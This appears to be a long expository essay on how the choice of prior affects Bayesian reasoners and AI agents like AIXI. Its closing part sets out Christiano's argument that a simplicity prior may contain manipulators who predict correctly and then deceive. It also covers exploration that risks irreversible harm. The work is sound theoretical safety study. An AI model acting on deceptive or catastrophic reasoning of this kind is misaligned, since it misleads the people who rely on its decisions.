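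Spreading probability evenly can also prevent learning. Suppose a reasoner treats every possible sequence of black and white for 101 ravens as equally likely, which gives the greatest entropy. It then sees that the first hundred ravens are black. Only two sequences remain, one ending in a black raven and one in a white, so its credence that the next raven is black is still 50%. Another reasoner might start by treating every *proportion* of black ravens as equally likely, which also has some claim to express ignorance. After the same hundred observations, its credence that the next raven is black would be 101/102, or about 99%.

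### Grue

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that a purely formal rule was unlikely to exclude the bad priors. He called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain future date, or blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and updating on it cannot favor either one, even though they predict different colors for emeralds not examined before that date. The same problem arose with the hypotheses that all ravens are black and that only the first hundred are.

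Goodman's main contribution was to answer the natural objection that grue is an artificial predicate because its definition mentions a date. He defined "bleen" the other way round, as blue if examined before the date and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", green is the artificial predicate, because it means grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise.

So a prior that supports ordinary predictions has to favour some predicates over others, and nothing in probability theory determines which. People seem to have such a preference without trying, but the designers of an AI have to build it in or make sure the AI acquires it. One way is to favour hypotheses that a short computer program can express, although the length of the program depends on the programming language.

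### How evidence washes out differences

The choice of prior may matter less than all this suggests. Stewart and Nielsen (2018), in *Another Approach to Consensus and Maximally Informed Opinions with Increasing Evidence*, write that subjective Bayesians usually answer complaints about arbitrary priors by saying that the initial differences are only temporary.

In the simplest case, enough evidence corrects a low prior. Bayes' theorem multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by the ratio of the likelihoods. Suppose each observation doubles the odds of the true hypothesis. A reasoner with a prior of 0.5 starts at odds of 1 to 1 and reaches 128 to 1, or 99.2%, after seven observations. With a prior of 0.001, the reasoner starts at odds of 1 to 999 and needs 17 observations to pass 99%.

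| Prior for the true hypothesis | Observations needed to pass 99% |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 |
| 0.001 | 17 |
| One in a billion | 37 |
| 0 | No number is enough |

A reasoner who was wrong by a factor of many millions needs only 30 more observations than one who was undecided. But weaker evidence requires many more observations. If each observation raises the odds by only 1%, a reasoner with a prior of 0.5 needs 462 observations, and one with a prior of 0.001 needs 1,156. If the rival hypotheses predict the same observations, as green and grue do before the date, no number of observations will change the odds between them.

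In 1962 the mathematicians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a far more general result, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture for economists, explains in detail. Let P and Q be the priors of two people who watch the same endless stream of data. After n observations, their disagreement is

dₙ = the largest value of |P(A | first n observations) − Q(A | first n observations)|

where A can be any event about the entire future. The theorem states that if P gives positive probability to every event to which Q does, then dₙ shrinks to zero with probability 1 according to Q. If the condition also holds in the other direction, both people are certain that they will end up agreeing.

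The lecture simulates a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One person starts out expecting heads on 11% of tosses, and the other on 89%. After 600 tosses, their predictions for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. The largest gap between their probabilities for any claim about the coin's future tosses, including its long-run behaviour, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. Across 80 simulated coins with various biases, this gap still averaged 0.30 after 2,000 tosses. It shrank most slowly for coins that hardly ever landed heads, because one person had started out thinking such coins extremely unlikely.

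Agreement about the next observation can thus come long before agreement about the distant future. In a more extreme example, a reasoner has a credence of 1% that emeralds will always be green, and spreads the other 99% evenly over a million hypotheses on which they turn blue after the first emerald observed, the second, and so on up to the millionth. After a thousand green emeralds, the reasoner is almost certain that the next one will be green, but its credence that they always will be is still about 1%. That credence passes 50% only after about 990,000 green emeralds. An AI with this sort of prior could predict the short term very well and still be badly wrong about the long-term results of its plans.

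### The condition on merging

The theorem's condition is stricter than it looks. Suppose one person is certain a coin lands heads 30% of the time, and another is certain it lands heads 75% of the time. Both regard every finite sequence of heads and tails as possible, so no observation ever proves either wrong. But each gives zero probability to the long-run frequency the other expects, and QuantEcon shows that dₙ stays at 1 forever.

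So the theorem shows only that evidence overcomes the differences between priors that already agree about what is possible. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) identifies which data streams bring about a weaker form of agreement, but again only for priors that start out close enough to each other. A critic can reasonably reply that we still have to choose a group of priors, even if we no longer have to choose a particular one.

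Two people can also agree and both be wrong. To get convergence to the truth, Q in the theorem has to be the process that generates the data. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this to learning machines, where a Bayesian mixture that gives the true process positive probability comes to match it in all its predictions. A machine that gives some credence to the hypothesis that all ravens are black will therefore learn this if it is true and the machine keeps observing ravens. This strong guarantee supports Bostrom's hope that AIs with moderately different priors would converge on most matters.

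### Priors that fail without ruling anything out

A prior that spreads its probability over all the possibilities is guaranteed to be safe for coins and dice. Diaconis and Freedman (1986) explain in *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* that this guarantee disappears when the number of possible outcomes is infinite.

In 1963 Freedman constructed a prior over all probability distributions on the positive whole numbers. The true distribution in his example is geometric, so the probability shrinks by a constant factor from each number to the next, and its parameter is 1/4. His prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of this distribution, but as data accumulate, a reasoner using this prior becomes certain that the parameter is 3/4.

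Bayesians replied that nobody would use such a prior, so Diaconis and Freedman looked at one that a practising statistician had proposed. The prior was meant for estimating a quantity from repeated measurements when the pattern of errors is symmetric but otherwise unknown. For some error patterns with three peaks, the Bayesian estimate never stops swinging between a value that is too high and one that is too low by the same amount, even though the plain average of the measurements would converge on the true value.

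Diaconis and Freedman accept that the data overwhelm the details of the prior in smooth problems with few unknowns, but they warn that with many unknowns "the prior can swamp the data, no matter how much data you have". An AI's model of the world would have an enormous number of unknowns.

*The trouble with Bayes (draft)*, a LessWrong post, describes a more everyday case. A reasoner wants to know what share of cancer patients survive, and has a prior over all the ways survival might depend on a patient's genes and other measurements. It learns that 80 of 100 randomly chosen patients survived. If the prior treats patients with different measurements as almost unrelated, the reasoner's estimate stays near 50%, even though the obvious estimate is about 80%. The reasoner with the maximum-entropy prior failed to learn about ravens for the same reason.

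The designer can repair the prior by assigning probabilities to the overall survival rate first and then to the details. But a similar problem can arise for any group of patients that someone might later ask about, and the post's author doubts that anyone could construct a prior that handles them all. This doesn't prove that no such prior exists, and in this example the estimate would eventually reach 80%. Still, the problem suggests that a prior must not only spread probability widely but also connect the cases, so that evidence about some bears on the others.

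Diaconis and Freedman recommend a precaution that designers could adopt. They generate imaginary data, compute the posterior, and change the prior if they would not be willing to believe the result. This would probably catch the cancer example, but only if someone thought to ask that question.

### Belot's charge of arrogance

A Bayesian reasoner can't warn anyone that its own prior is bad. Belot (2013) argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* that this is a defect in Bayesianism itself.

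Suppose a reasoner sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is periodic, meaning that it repeats one block of digits forever. Any finite stretch is compatible with both answers. Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the reasoner has seen so far, some further digits would bring its credence that the sequence is periodic to 50% or more and others would bring it below 50%.

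An adversary who knew the prior could exploit this by showing digits that raise the credence above 50%, then digits that lower it again, and so on forever. The reasoner would never settle on an answer. Belot proves that, by a standard topological definition, all but a negligible set of sequences behave this way. Yet by the convergence theorems, every Bayesian is certain of reaching the truth on this question, so the reasoner must give probability zero to meeting such a sequence.

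Belot grants that any other open-minded method would also fail on typical sequences. He objects that the Bayesian reasoner is certain its own method won't. Someone who chooses a prior and thinks there is a small chance it will mislead them forever seems modest and sensible, but Bayesianism counts this as incoherent.

How worrying this is depends on the definition of "typical". *Pride and Probability*, by Zaffora Blando, gives the example of a fair coin, which will land heads half the time in the long run with probability 1, even though the sequences in which it does so are negligible by Belot's topological definition. Few people would call it arrogant to expect this of a fair coin. Zaffora Blando also proves that convergence is topologically typical for several natural classes of problems, although every sufficiently complex class contains problems for which it isn't. *Bayesian Humility*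 (Elga 2016) offers another reply, which is to drop countable additivity, the rule that extends the addition of probabilities to infinitely many possibilities. Bayesians who drop it can be less than certain that they will converge.

For a safety guarantee, the reasoner's certainty matters more than the size of the set. An AI would be certain of eventually reaching the truth on such questions whether its prior was excellent or terrible, so its designers could not judge the prior by asking the AI whether it expects to succeed.

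### When the true hypothesis is missing

The guarantees of convergence to the truth also require some form of realizability, the assumption that the prior gives the true hypothesis positive probability. For a continuous quantity such as a coin's bias, it can be enough for the prior to cover the region around the true value. When this assumption fails, the problem is called misspecification. Jewson (2026) reports in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that the assumptions behind a Bayesian analysis are almost never exactly true in practice, and that collecting more data generally doesn't fix a wrong model.

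A misspecified reasoner does not usually remain undecided. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the simplest case, in which there is a finite list of hypotheses and the truth is not on it. Under standard conditions, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth:

D = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / q(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of an outcome and q(x) is the probability that the hypothesis gives it. If a coin is fair but a reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 40% or 70% of the time, the divergences are 0.020 and 0.087. After 100 tosses with 50 heads, a reasoner that started with equal confidence in both is 99.9% confident in the false 40% hypothesis.

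The closest hypothesis in this sense may be wrong about the very thing that matters. Suppose an AI runs a power grid. On half of all days demand is high, and each day there is separately a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disastrous failure. The AI considers two hypotheses:

| | Chance of high demand | Chance of failure each day |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 1 in 1,000 |
| Hypothesis A | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
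| Hypothesis B | 40% | 1 in 1,000 |

Over 1,000 days, the AI sees 500 days of high demand and one failure. The failure alone favours B by a thousand to one. But B's small daily errors about demand add up, so the evidence as a whole favours A by about two million to one. The AI applies Bayes' theorem correctly, yet becomes almost certain of a hypothesis that understates the danger by a factor of a thousand, and on average further data makes it more certain. *Simulation-based Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (2025) similarly warns that the closest model may not be desirable, especially when the data contain outliers.

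The obvious remedy is to add a hypothesis that is right about both demand and failures. This works if somebody thinks of one, but Jewson points out that even very complex models can be misspecified. Another remedy is to raise the likelihood to a power below 1, so that each observation counts for less. With a power of one half, the AI's odds in favour of A would fall from two million to about 1,400. The AI would be less overconfident but would still favour A.

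Slower updating can help more in other cases. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, tested a simple regression model that assumed all data points were equally noisy when the noise actually varied. As the sample grew, standard Bayesian updating favoured increasingly complicated models. A method that slowed updating by raising the likelihood to a power learned from the data gave encouraging results.

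### Acts that cannot be undone

Even when the prior does give the true hypothesis some probability, convergence may come too late. Suppose two AIs can each release an engineered microbe to clean up pollution, and the microbe would destroy the food chain in the sea. Every small trial doubles the odds that it would cause this disaster. Each AI will release the microbe if its credence in the disaster is below 5%. One starts with a prior of 50% and the other with 0.1%. After 17 trials both would be more than 99% sure of the disaster, as subjective Bayesians expect. But if they have to decide after five trials, the first has a credence of 97% and refuses, while the second has a credence of 3.1% and goes ahead.

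A good Bayesian agent can work out whether further evidence is worth waiting for, but it uses the same prior to do so. Suppose the disaster would reduce utility by 100 units and a full set of trials would reduce it by 1. An AI with a prior of 0.1% for the disaster expects the trials to save at most 0.1 units, so it skips them. An AI with a prior of 50% expects them to save up to 50, so it runs them. The merging theorem also assumes that both reasoners see the same data, but agents that act differently will see different data.

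Some formal guarantees for learning agents hide this problem. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) illustrates it with an agent that must choose between two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"), and the agent has no way to tell which is which. Asymptotic optimality, a common definition of success, only requires an agent to do as well as possible from wherever it ends up. An agent in Hell meets this standard because every action there is equally bad.

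Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent guaranteed to become optimal in the strong sense in any computable environment has to keep trying everything, because some untested course of action might be better. If no course of action in its actual environment earns nearly the maximum reward forever, then every event, including the agent's own destruction, either happens eventually or becomes permanently out of the agent's reach. An agent could avoid this by exploring less, but it would lose the guarantee of learning the best way to act.

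Outside help can ease this dilemma. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) show in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, an agent either asks a mentor constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's way of acting is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask less and less often and remain almost as safe as the mentor. The agent has to recognise unfamiliar situations, and in the 2025 paper Plaut and colleagues give it a measure of how similar any two situations are. Someone has to choose that measure before the agent has any evidence about which similarities matter.

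## The simplicity prior and the agents built on it

In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior for every prediction problem. It gives some probability to each hypothesis that a computer program can express, and more to hypotheses with shorter programs. Designers who adopted it wouldn't have to find a new prior for each subject, or decide case by case that green is a better predicate than grue. They would still have to choose which computer the programs are written for, and that choice matters much more for an AI that acts than for one that only predicts.

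### Weighting hypotheses by program length

A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can run any program, and a program is a string of zeros and ones. Imagine tossing a fair coin to write the program. A particular 10-bit program comes up with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000, and a particular 20-bit program with a probability of about 1 in a million. Solomonoff's prior probability for some data x is the probability that the output of such a random program begins with x:

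M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)

The sum covers every program p whose output begins with x, and |p| is the length of p in bits. Adding unused bits to the end of a program does not make it a new one. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, or K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints x.

Suppose the data so far are 0101. The probability that the next digit is 0 is M(01010) / [M(01010) + M(01011)]. A short program can print 01 over and over, whereas a program that prints 0101 and then breaks the pattern usually needs extra instructions, so 0 is more likely. The same reasoning favours the hypothesis that emeralds are green over the hypothesis that they are grue. If the grue hypothesis needs 30 more bits to store the date and the change of colour, it starts with about a billionth of the green hypothesis's weight.

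The prior gives every computable hypothesis positive weight, so the convergence theorems apply to any data from a computable process, even one with a random element. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains another guarantee, which holds for any data. A predictor's loss on each digit is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the digit that appeared, so a 50% guess loses 1 bit and a confident correct prediction loses almost nothing. If a rival predictor has weight w in the mixture, the mixture's total loss never exceeds the rival's by more than −log₂ w bits. For example, a rival with weight 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can never get more than 100 bits ahead, even if the data go on forever.

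This limits the total error but not where it falls. All 100 bits could fall on one prediction, which would mean giving a probability of about 10⁻³⁰ to something that then happens. That would hardly matter to someone who forecasts the weather every day, but it could matter a great deal to an AI deciding whether to release a microbe into the sea.

Supporters also think the prior largely solves the problem of misspecification. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that the prior completes the Bayesian framework, because the world follows precise rules and every physical system we know of is computable. Sterkenburg points out that this is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. But it is far weaker than the assumptions behind most statistical models.

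### What the choice of machine changes

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, imagines a version of Python in which programmers must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. Most programs become far longer. But Python's exec command runs any text in quotation marks as a program, so a programmer can type exec the long way and then put an ordinary program in quotation marks after it. This adds about 44 characters, however long the program is.

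The invariance theorem generalises this trick. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that for every x

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant is roughly the length of the program that makes one machine imitate the other, and it doesn't depend on x. Many people conclude that the choice of machine hardly matters.

However, the weights depend exponentially on length. Suppose the constant is 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters:

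| | Length of hypothesis A | Length of hypothesis B | Weight of A relative to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| On machine U | 500 bits | 500 bits | 1 |
| On machine V | 400 bits | 500 bits | 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰ |

Two AIs that differed only in their choice of machine could start with odds for B that are a factor of 10³⁰ apart. If B is true, the AI with the lower odds needs 100 observations that each double them to make up the difference, or about 7,000 that each raise them by 1%.

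Sterkenburg notes that the theorem is reassuring only if we choose the machines before the sequence. For any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per digit shrinks toward zero as the sequence grows. But an AI already has its data, and for any given sequence, some pairs of machines give complexities that differ by as much as you like.

Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains the prior's success. The same family of priors results from using any computable set of positive weights over the hypotheses, or from replacing the fair coin with a biased one. The guarantees follow from giving every hypothesis in the class some weight, so a designer can't use them to justify the preference for short programs that was supposed to deal with grue.

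### Putnam's diagonal argument

A designer who has settled on a machine still can't compute the prior. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the underlying reason in 1963, when he criticised Rudolf Carnap's attempts to find a formal rule for learning from experience. Putnam thought such a rule should eventually detect any computable pattern and that a computer should be able to follow it, but he proved that no rule can meet both requirements.

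The proof takes any computable rule and builds a binary sequence that the rule fails to predict. If the rule gives a probability above 50% that the first digit is 1, the proof makes that digit 0. Otherwise, it makes it 1. It chooses each later digit the same way, using the rule's prediction from the digits so far. The rule therefore never gives more than 50% to the digit that comes next. Yet the sequence is computable, because anyone can generate it by running the rule and following these steps.

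Solomonoff's prior detects every computable pattern, so it can't be computable. A computer can only approximate M(x) from below. It runs more and more programs for longer and longer, and adds 2^(−|p|) to a running total whenever a program p prints x. The total never falls and it approaches M(x), but nobody can tell how close it is, because a program that has run for a year without printing anything might still print x.

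Predictions are harder still, because each one is a ratio of such totals. While the totals are still rising, the ratio can move away from the right answer as well as towards it. An AI would have to stop at some point and use the current figure. Only a computable stopping rule can be programmed, and it would make the whole procedure computable, so Putnam's argument would apply. Sterkenburg concludes that there is no universal prediction method.

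*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) connects the prior's uncomputability to the arbitrary choice of machine. No computable approximation has the same long-run behaviour as the prior, so anyone who relies on approximations to get around the uncomputability can't also defend the choice of machine by saying that different choices lead to agreement in the long run.

The simplicity prior's uncomputability is tolerable when the prior serves as a standard for ideal belief, but it is a serious problem for a safety guarantee, because the theorems are about the ideal prior and the AI would be using something else.

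### AIXI

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter built an ideal agent, AIXI, on Solomonoff's prior. At each step AIXI takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Its hypotheses are environments, which give a probability for every observation and reward after any series of actions. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each possible history. AIXI follows the policy π with the highest value of

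V(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) × V_ν(π)

The sum runs over roughly all computable environments ν, and V_ν(π) is the average reward the policy π would earn in ν, with early rewards usually counting for more than late ones. After each observation, AIXI updates the weights by Bayes' theorem and chooses the action with the highest expected reward over the rest of its life.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Hutter proposed the same sum as a measure of intelligence. AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible by that measure, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the formal upper limit. The report notes that other agents can beat AIXI in particular environments, but none can earn more reward on average when environments are weighted by AIXI's own prior.

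AIXI is even harder to compute than Solomonoff's predictions. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that no algorithm, however long it runs, converges to AIXI's exact choices, though an algorithm can converge to a policy that is nearly as good.

AIXI learns to predict the results of its actions, but it doesn't generally learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. A bad prior can therefore leave it with false beliefs about actions it never takes.

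### The dogmatic prior

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to make AIXI follow almost any policy by changing only its universal machine. Suppose an AIXI agent runs a greenhouse, and its reward is the harvest as a share of the largest possible harvest. Changing the machine could make the agent follow a poor policy, such as watering the plants once a week, that earns about 0.02 when other policies would earn 0.9.

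The construction starts from an ordinary universal prior, ξ, and adds an environment that behaves exactly as ξ predicts as long as the agent sticks to the weekly watering. If the agent ever deviates, the reward is 0 forever, an outcome Leike and Hutter call hell. A computer can simulate this environment about as well as it can simulate ξ, so the environment is a legitimate hypothesis.

The new prior gives a weight of 1/2 to the hell environment and ε/2 to ξ, where ε is a small number such as 0.01. (The weights don't have to add up to 1.) Because the new prior includes ξ, it gives every computable environment some positive weight and is as universal as the old one. After rescaling, the agent's credence in the hell environment is 1 / (1 + ε), or about 99%.

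Now the agent has to choose an action:

| What the agent does | Reward if the hell is real (99%) | Reward if it isn't (1%) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps watering once a week | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Tries anything else | 0 | At most 1 | At most 0.0099 |

So the agent keeps watering once a week. While it does, both parts of the prior predict the same observations, because they differ only about what happens after a departure from this schedule. The likelihoods are therefore equal, the 99% stays at 99%, and the agent makes the same choice every week. It will change its behaviour only if the reward it expects from weekly watering falls to around ε or lower, when a departure would risk little reward.

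This case doesn't violate the conditions for convergence. The true environment has positive prior probability, and the agent's predictions about its own rewards are accurate. It updates correctly on everything it sees. But the only observation that could correct its false belief is one it never makes because of that belief.

Leike and Hutter give a starker example. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and its dogmatic prior favours a policy that gets every third digit right. The agent keeps to that policy and does worse than one that guesses at random. A version of AIXI that considers only the next reward would avoid this problem, because the threat of a bad future has no effect on it, but it would be poorly suited to looking after people's long-term interests.

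They also construct an indifference prior for an agent that counts reward only from its first m steps. The universal machine uses the first m digits of every program to scramble the agent's actions, reversing an action if its digit is 1 and leaving it alone if the digit is 0. Since the prior treats these digits as coin tosses, the agent expects its actions to have no influence on what it sees during those m steps. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and the agent's behavior depends on how its programmers told it to break ties.

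### Why AIXI has no invariance theorem

Solomonoff's predictor receives the same data whatever it predicts, so a badly chosen universal Turing machine causes only a limited number of extra mistakes. An agent's data depend on its actions, and a badly chosen machine can stop the agent from ever collecting the data that would correct its beliefs. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI.

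The claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is then much weaker. An AIXI that uses one machine can score close to the lowest possible intelligence when a different machine sets the weights. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, scores close to the highest possible intelligence on some machine. Leike and Hutter therefore call AIXI a relative theory that depends on the choice of machine.

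Supporters had also pointed out that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This is true whichever machine AIXI uses, but it is also true of every other policy. For any policy and any rival that acts differently, there is a computable environment that rewards an action the policy takes and gives the rival nothing.

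These results support the step in the first section's argument that two AIs with the same goals could behave very differently even if neither makes a Bayesian error. The two greenhouse agents have the same goal, both use universal priors, and could even begin with the same observations, but one waters once a week forever while the other learns to grow tomatoes.

### Unnatural machines

An obvious objection is that no sensible designer would choose such a machine, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. On the machine for the indifference prior, every program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has steps.

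On an ordinary machine, a hypothesis in which any departure from weekly watering leads to hell takes extra bits to describe. If it took 50 more bits than a simple rival, it would have about 10⁻¹⁵ of the rival's weight, too little to keep the agent from trying something that might multiply its harvest by 45. This is a good reason to expect a typical AIXI not to be so dogmatic.

A definition of "natural" is still missing. One idea is to accept a machine only if it and a standard machine can each imitate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter point out that someone then has to choose the standard machine. The test could also accept the dogmatic machine. With an ε of 0.01, the dogmatic machine can imitate the original with only 7 extra bits. For the original to imitate the dogmatic machine, its program must describe the original machine, the favoured policy and ε, and this description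 could be short if the policy is as simple as doing nothing.

In 2010 the physicist Markus Müller tried to choose among the machines by giving each one a probability based on how easily other machines could imitate it. He looked for a set of probabilities that would stay the same when he repeated the process, and proved that none exists.

### Exploration and its dangers

The other main reply changes the agent instead of the prior. The dogmatic AIXI fails because it never tries anything else, so designers could make it explore. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks one hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to its credences, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. It then updates on what it saw and picks again.

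In the greenhouse, the agent would draw a hypothesis from the ordinary part of its prior about once in every 100 draws. Sooner or later it would draw one under which the best policy is to water every day. If the agent tried this and the reward didn't drop to 0, the hell hypothesis would be refuted immediately. Leike proves that, in a broad class of environments, Thompson sampling eventually performs as well as the best policy available from the agent's current situation. This counts against the claim that Bayesian agents can't recover from bad priors.

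Some hells are real, however, and Thompson sampling can lead an agent into them. The AI described earlier refused to release its microbe because it was 97% confident of disaster. Under Thompson sampling, it would have a 3% chance on each draw of acting as if the microbe were harmless. If it drew 20 times without running more trials, it would have about a 46% chance of releasing the microbe at some point.

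Leike's guarantee that the agent loses little compared with the best policy applies only if the agent can recover from its mistakes. Leike and Hutter had already raised a similar worry about BayesExp, an earlier agent that adds bursts of exploration to AIXI. To meet its guarantee, BayesExp has to try things it already considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

Exploration works well in a greenhouse, where a failed experiment kills only a few plants. Where a mistake is permanent, the agent has to trust its prior about what is dangerous, try the action and see, or ask a mentor, as Plaut and colleagues proposed. Telling the agent to explore only where mistakes are reversible works only if it already has accurate beliefs about which mistakes are reversible.

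### Agents that belong to the world they predict

AIXI's model of the world also leaves out AIXI itself. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons from outside the game. A real AI runs on hardware that people can switch off, copy or modify. Because AIXI isn't computable, its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI, so realizability fails when two of them interact.

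Wyeth and Hutter examine a direct repair, in which the agent uses the universal prior to predict its own actions along with everything else. They consider an environment that copies the agent's last action back to it as a reward. For some sequences of actions, the universal prior's predictions never settle on this pattern, which a person would notice immediately. As far as anyone knows, only an adversary would choose these sequences, and the agent might never choose them itself. Rescaling the prior so that its probabilities add up to 1 fixes the problem when the environment is deterministic.

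*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) presents the most complete theory of this kind so far. Each agent's hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent itself. The theory uses reflective oracles to avoid Putnam-style contradictions when agents predict each other. These are imaginary devices that answer questions about machines with access to the same device, sometimes at random. The true universe is then among the hypotheses even if it contains other agents of the same type.

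This solves the realizability problem in theory, but dogmatic priors are still possible. Meulemans and colleagues adapt Leike and Hutter's construction to agents that plan a fixed number of steps ahead. For some choice of universal machine, such an agent never settles on the policy that is best by its own beliefs, even though it gives the true universe positive probability. This disproved an earlier conjecture that only exotic sets of hypotheses would cause this failure. Agents that plan further and further ahead do better, but the theorem about them guarantees only that they act nearly optimally by their own beliefs.

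Meulemans and colleagues replace a free choice of prior with Solomonoff's, but write that "we instead introduced an arbitrary choice of reference universal machine". They respond by proving some results that hold for every machine. For example, under the prior, an agent's own behaviour is always evidence about its surroundings, because a universe full of similar agents takes fewer bits to describe than a universe full of different ones. A designer can use such results without finding the right machine, but none of them rules out dogmatism.

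### Could simple hypotheses contain manipulators?

Leike and Hutter's bad priors need a badly chosen machine. In 2016 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's prior might be dangerous on perfectly ordinary machines, because some of its hypotheses contain intelligent beings with aims of their own. People who accept the argument call the prior "malign". It has five premises:

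1. Some short programs simulate whole universes in which intelligent beings evolve.
2. Some of these beings want to influence other universes, including any where someone uses Solomonoff's prior to make important decisions.
3. They can work out which events in their universe the program reads off as its output, and they can control those events.
4. If they use this control to reproduce the data that a decision-maker has seen so far, their program will have a large share of the decision-maker's posterior.
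5. When an important decision comes up, they can change the output to suit their aims, and the decision-maker's predictions will change with it.

The simplicity prior covers all possible programs, and a program's running time doesn't affect its weight. A program that simulates ten billion years of evolution before it prints anything has the same weight as a program of the same length that prints immediately.

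Xu tries to estimate how short such a program could be, using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by a simple rule. He allows about 4 bytes for the rule, 8 for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 to say which cell to read and when. Rounding up generously, he suggests between 10 and 1,000 bytes. He admits that the figure for the starting pattern is a guess. Wyeth, in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), adds that life has to evolve fairly early, because it may take many bits to specify a very late moment. Xu's answer is that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. It seems likely that at least one short program contains intelligent life, so most of the dispute has to be about the other premises.

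The beings might not bother to simulate other universes, because doing so would take a great deal of computing power that they could use for things they value at home. Wyeth suspects that caring so much about other mathematically possible universes is a philosophical mistake. Different civilisations might also exert opposing influences that cancel out. Xu replies that the argument needs only one simple universe whose inhabitants are interested. If 100 equally influential civilisations wanted different things, each could act with a probability of 1%, so they would rarely interfere with each other.

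Controlling the output looks harder. The instructions for reading the output are part of the program but not of the simulated universe, so the inhabitants cannot observe which cell the program reads, or whether it swaps the ones and zeros. Defenders answer that the inhabitants could guess the simplest ways of reading their universe and send messages through many of them at once. This might work for some programs, but every wrong guess reduces the share of programs that output what the inhabitants want.

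The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, points out that the argument requires that using the prior take much more computational power than understanding it well enough to control it. Otherwise beings in a computable universe couldn't predict what someone with an uncomputable prior would do. A commenter replied that such gaps are common, since one algorithm can solve a problem far more efficiently than another. That is true of ordinary problems, but it doesn't establish that there is a more efficient way to predict what someone using this prior would do.

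### How much weight the manipulators would have

The fourth premise is the most technical, and the argument probably depends on it more than on any other.

The hypothesis that the data come from a camera in our own universe requires a long program. The program has to specify the laws of physics and the starting conditions, and then pick out one camera from everything else in the universe. The manipulators' program has to specify their universe and where in it to read the output. If the manipulators deliberately simulate important decision-makers, their choice already narrows down which camera it is, so the program doesn't need extra bits for that part.

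Xu estimates how much the manipulators could gain by being selective. They could ignore everyone whose universal machine makes the manipulators' universe complicated to describe, which might leave between one in a million and one in a billion. They could also ignore unimportant decisions, which might leave one in a thousand. Together, these two restrictions would multiply their weight on the remaining decisions by between 10⁹ and 10¹², equivalent to saving 30 to 40 bits.

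If the honest hypothesis takes 10,000 bits and the manipulators' program takes 10,020, the honest hypothesis has about a million times more weight. If the manipulators shorten their program by 30 bits, it has about 1,000 times more weight than the honest hypothesis, and if they shorten it by 40, about a million times more. Nobody can estimate either length to within 20 bits, and a different choice of machine could change the difference by 100 bits in either direction. So we can't use these estimates to tell whether the prior is malign or safe.

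A program can predict correctly for years and then start to deceive without containing an instruction to switch. The inhabitants decide to switch, and their decision follows from the same short rules as everything else in their universe. The objection that such a program must be longer than one that just predicts correctly, because it needs this instruction, therefore does not refute the premise.

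A better objection from Wyeth is that the manipulators lose weight over time. Each important moment that passes normally refutes the hypothesis that someone would interfere at that moment. Only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so the threat eventually fades. Wyeth concedes that this could take many years, and the AI might make its most important decisions early.

### Whether the manipulation would be a mistake

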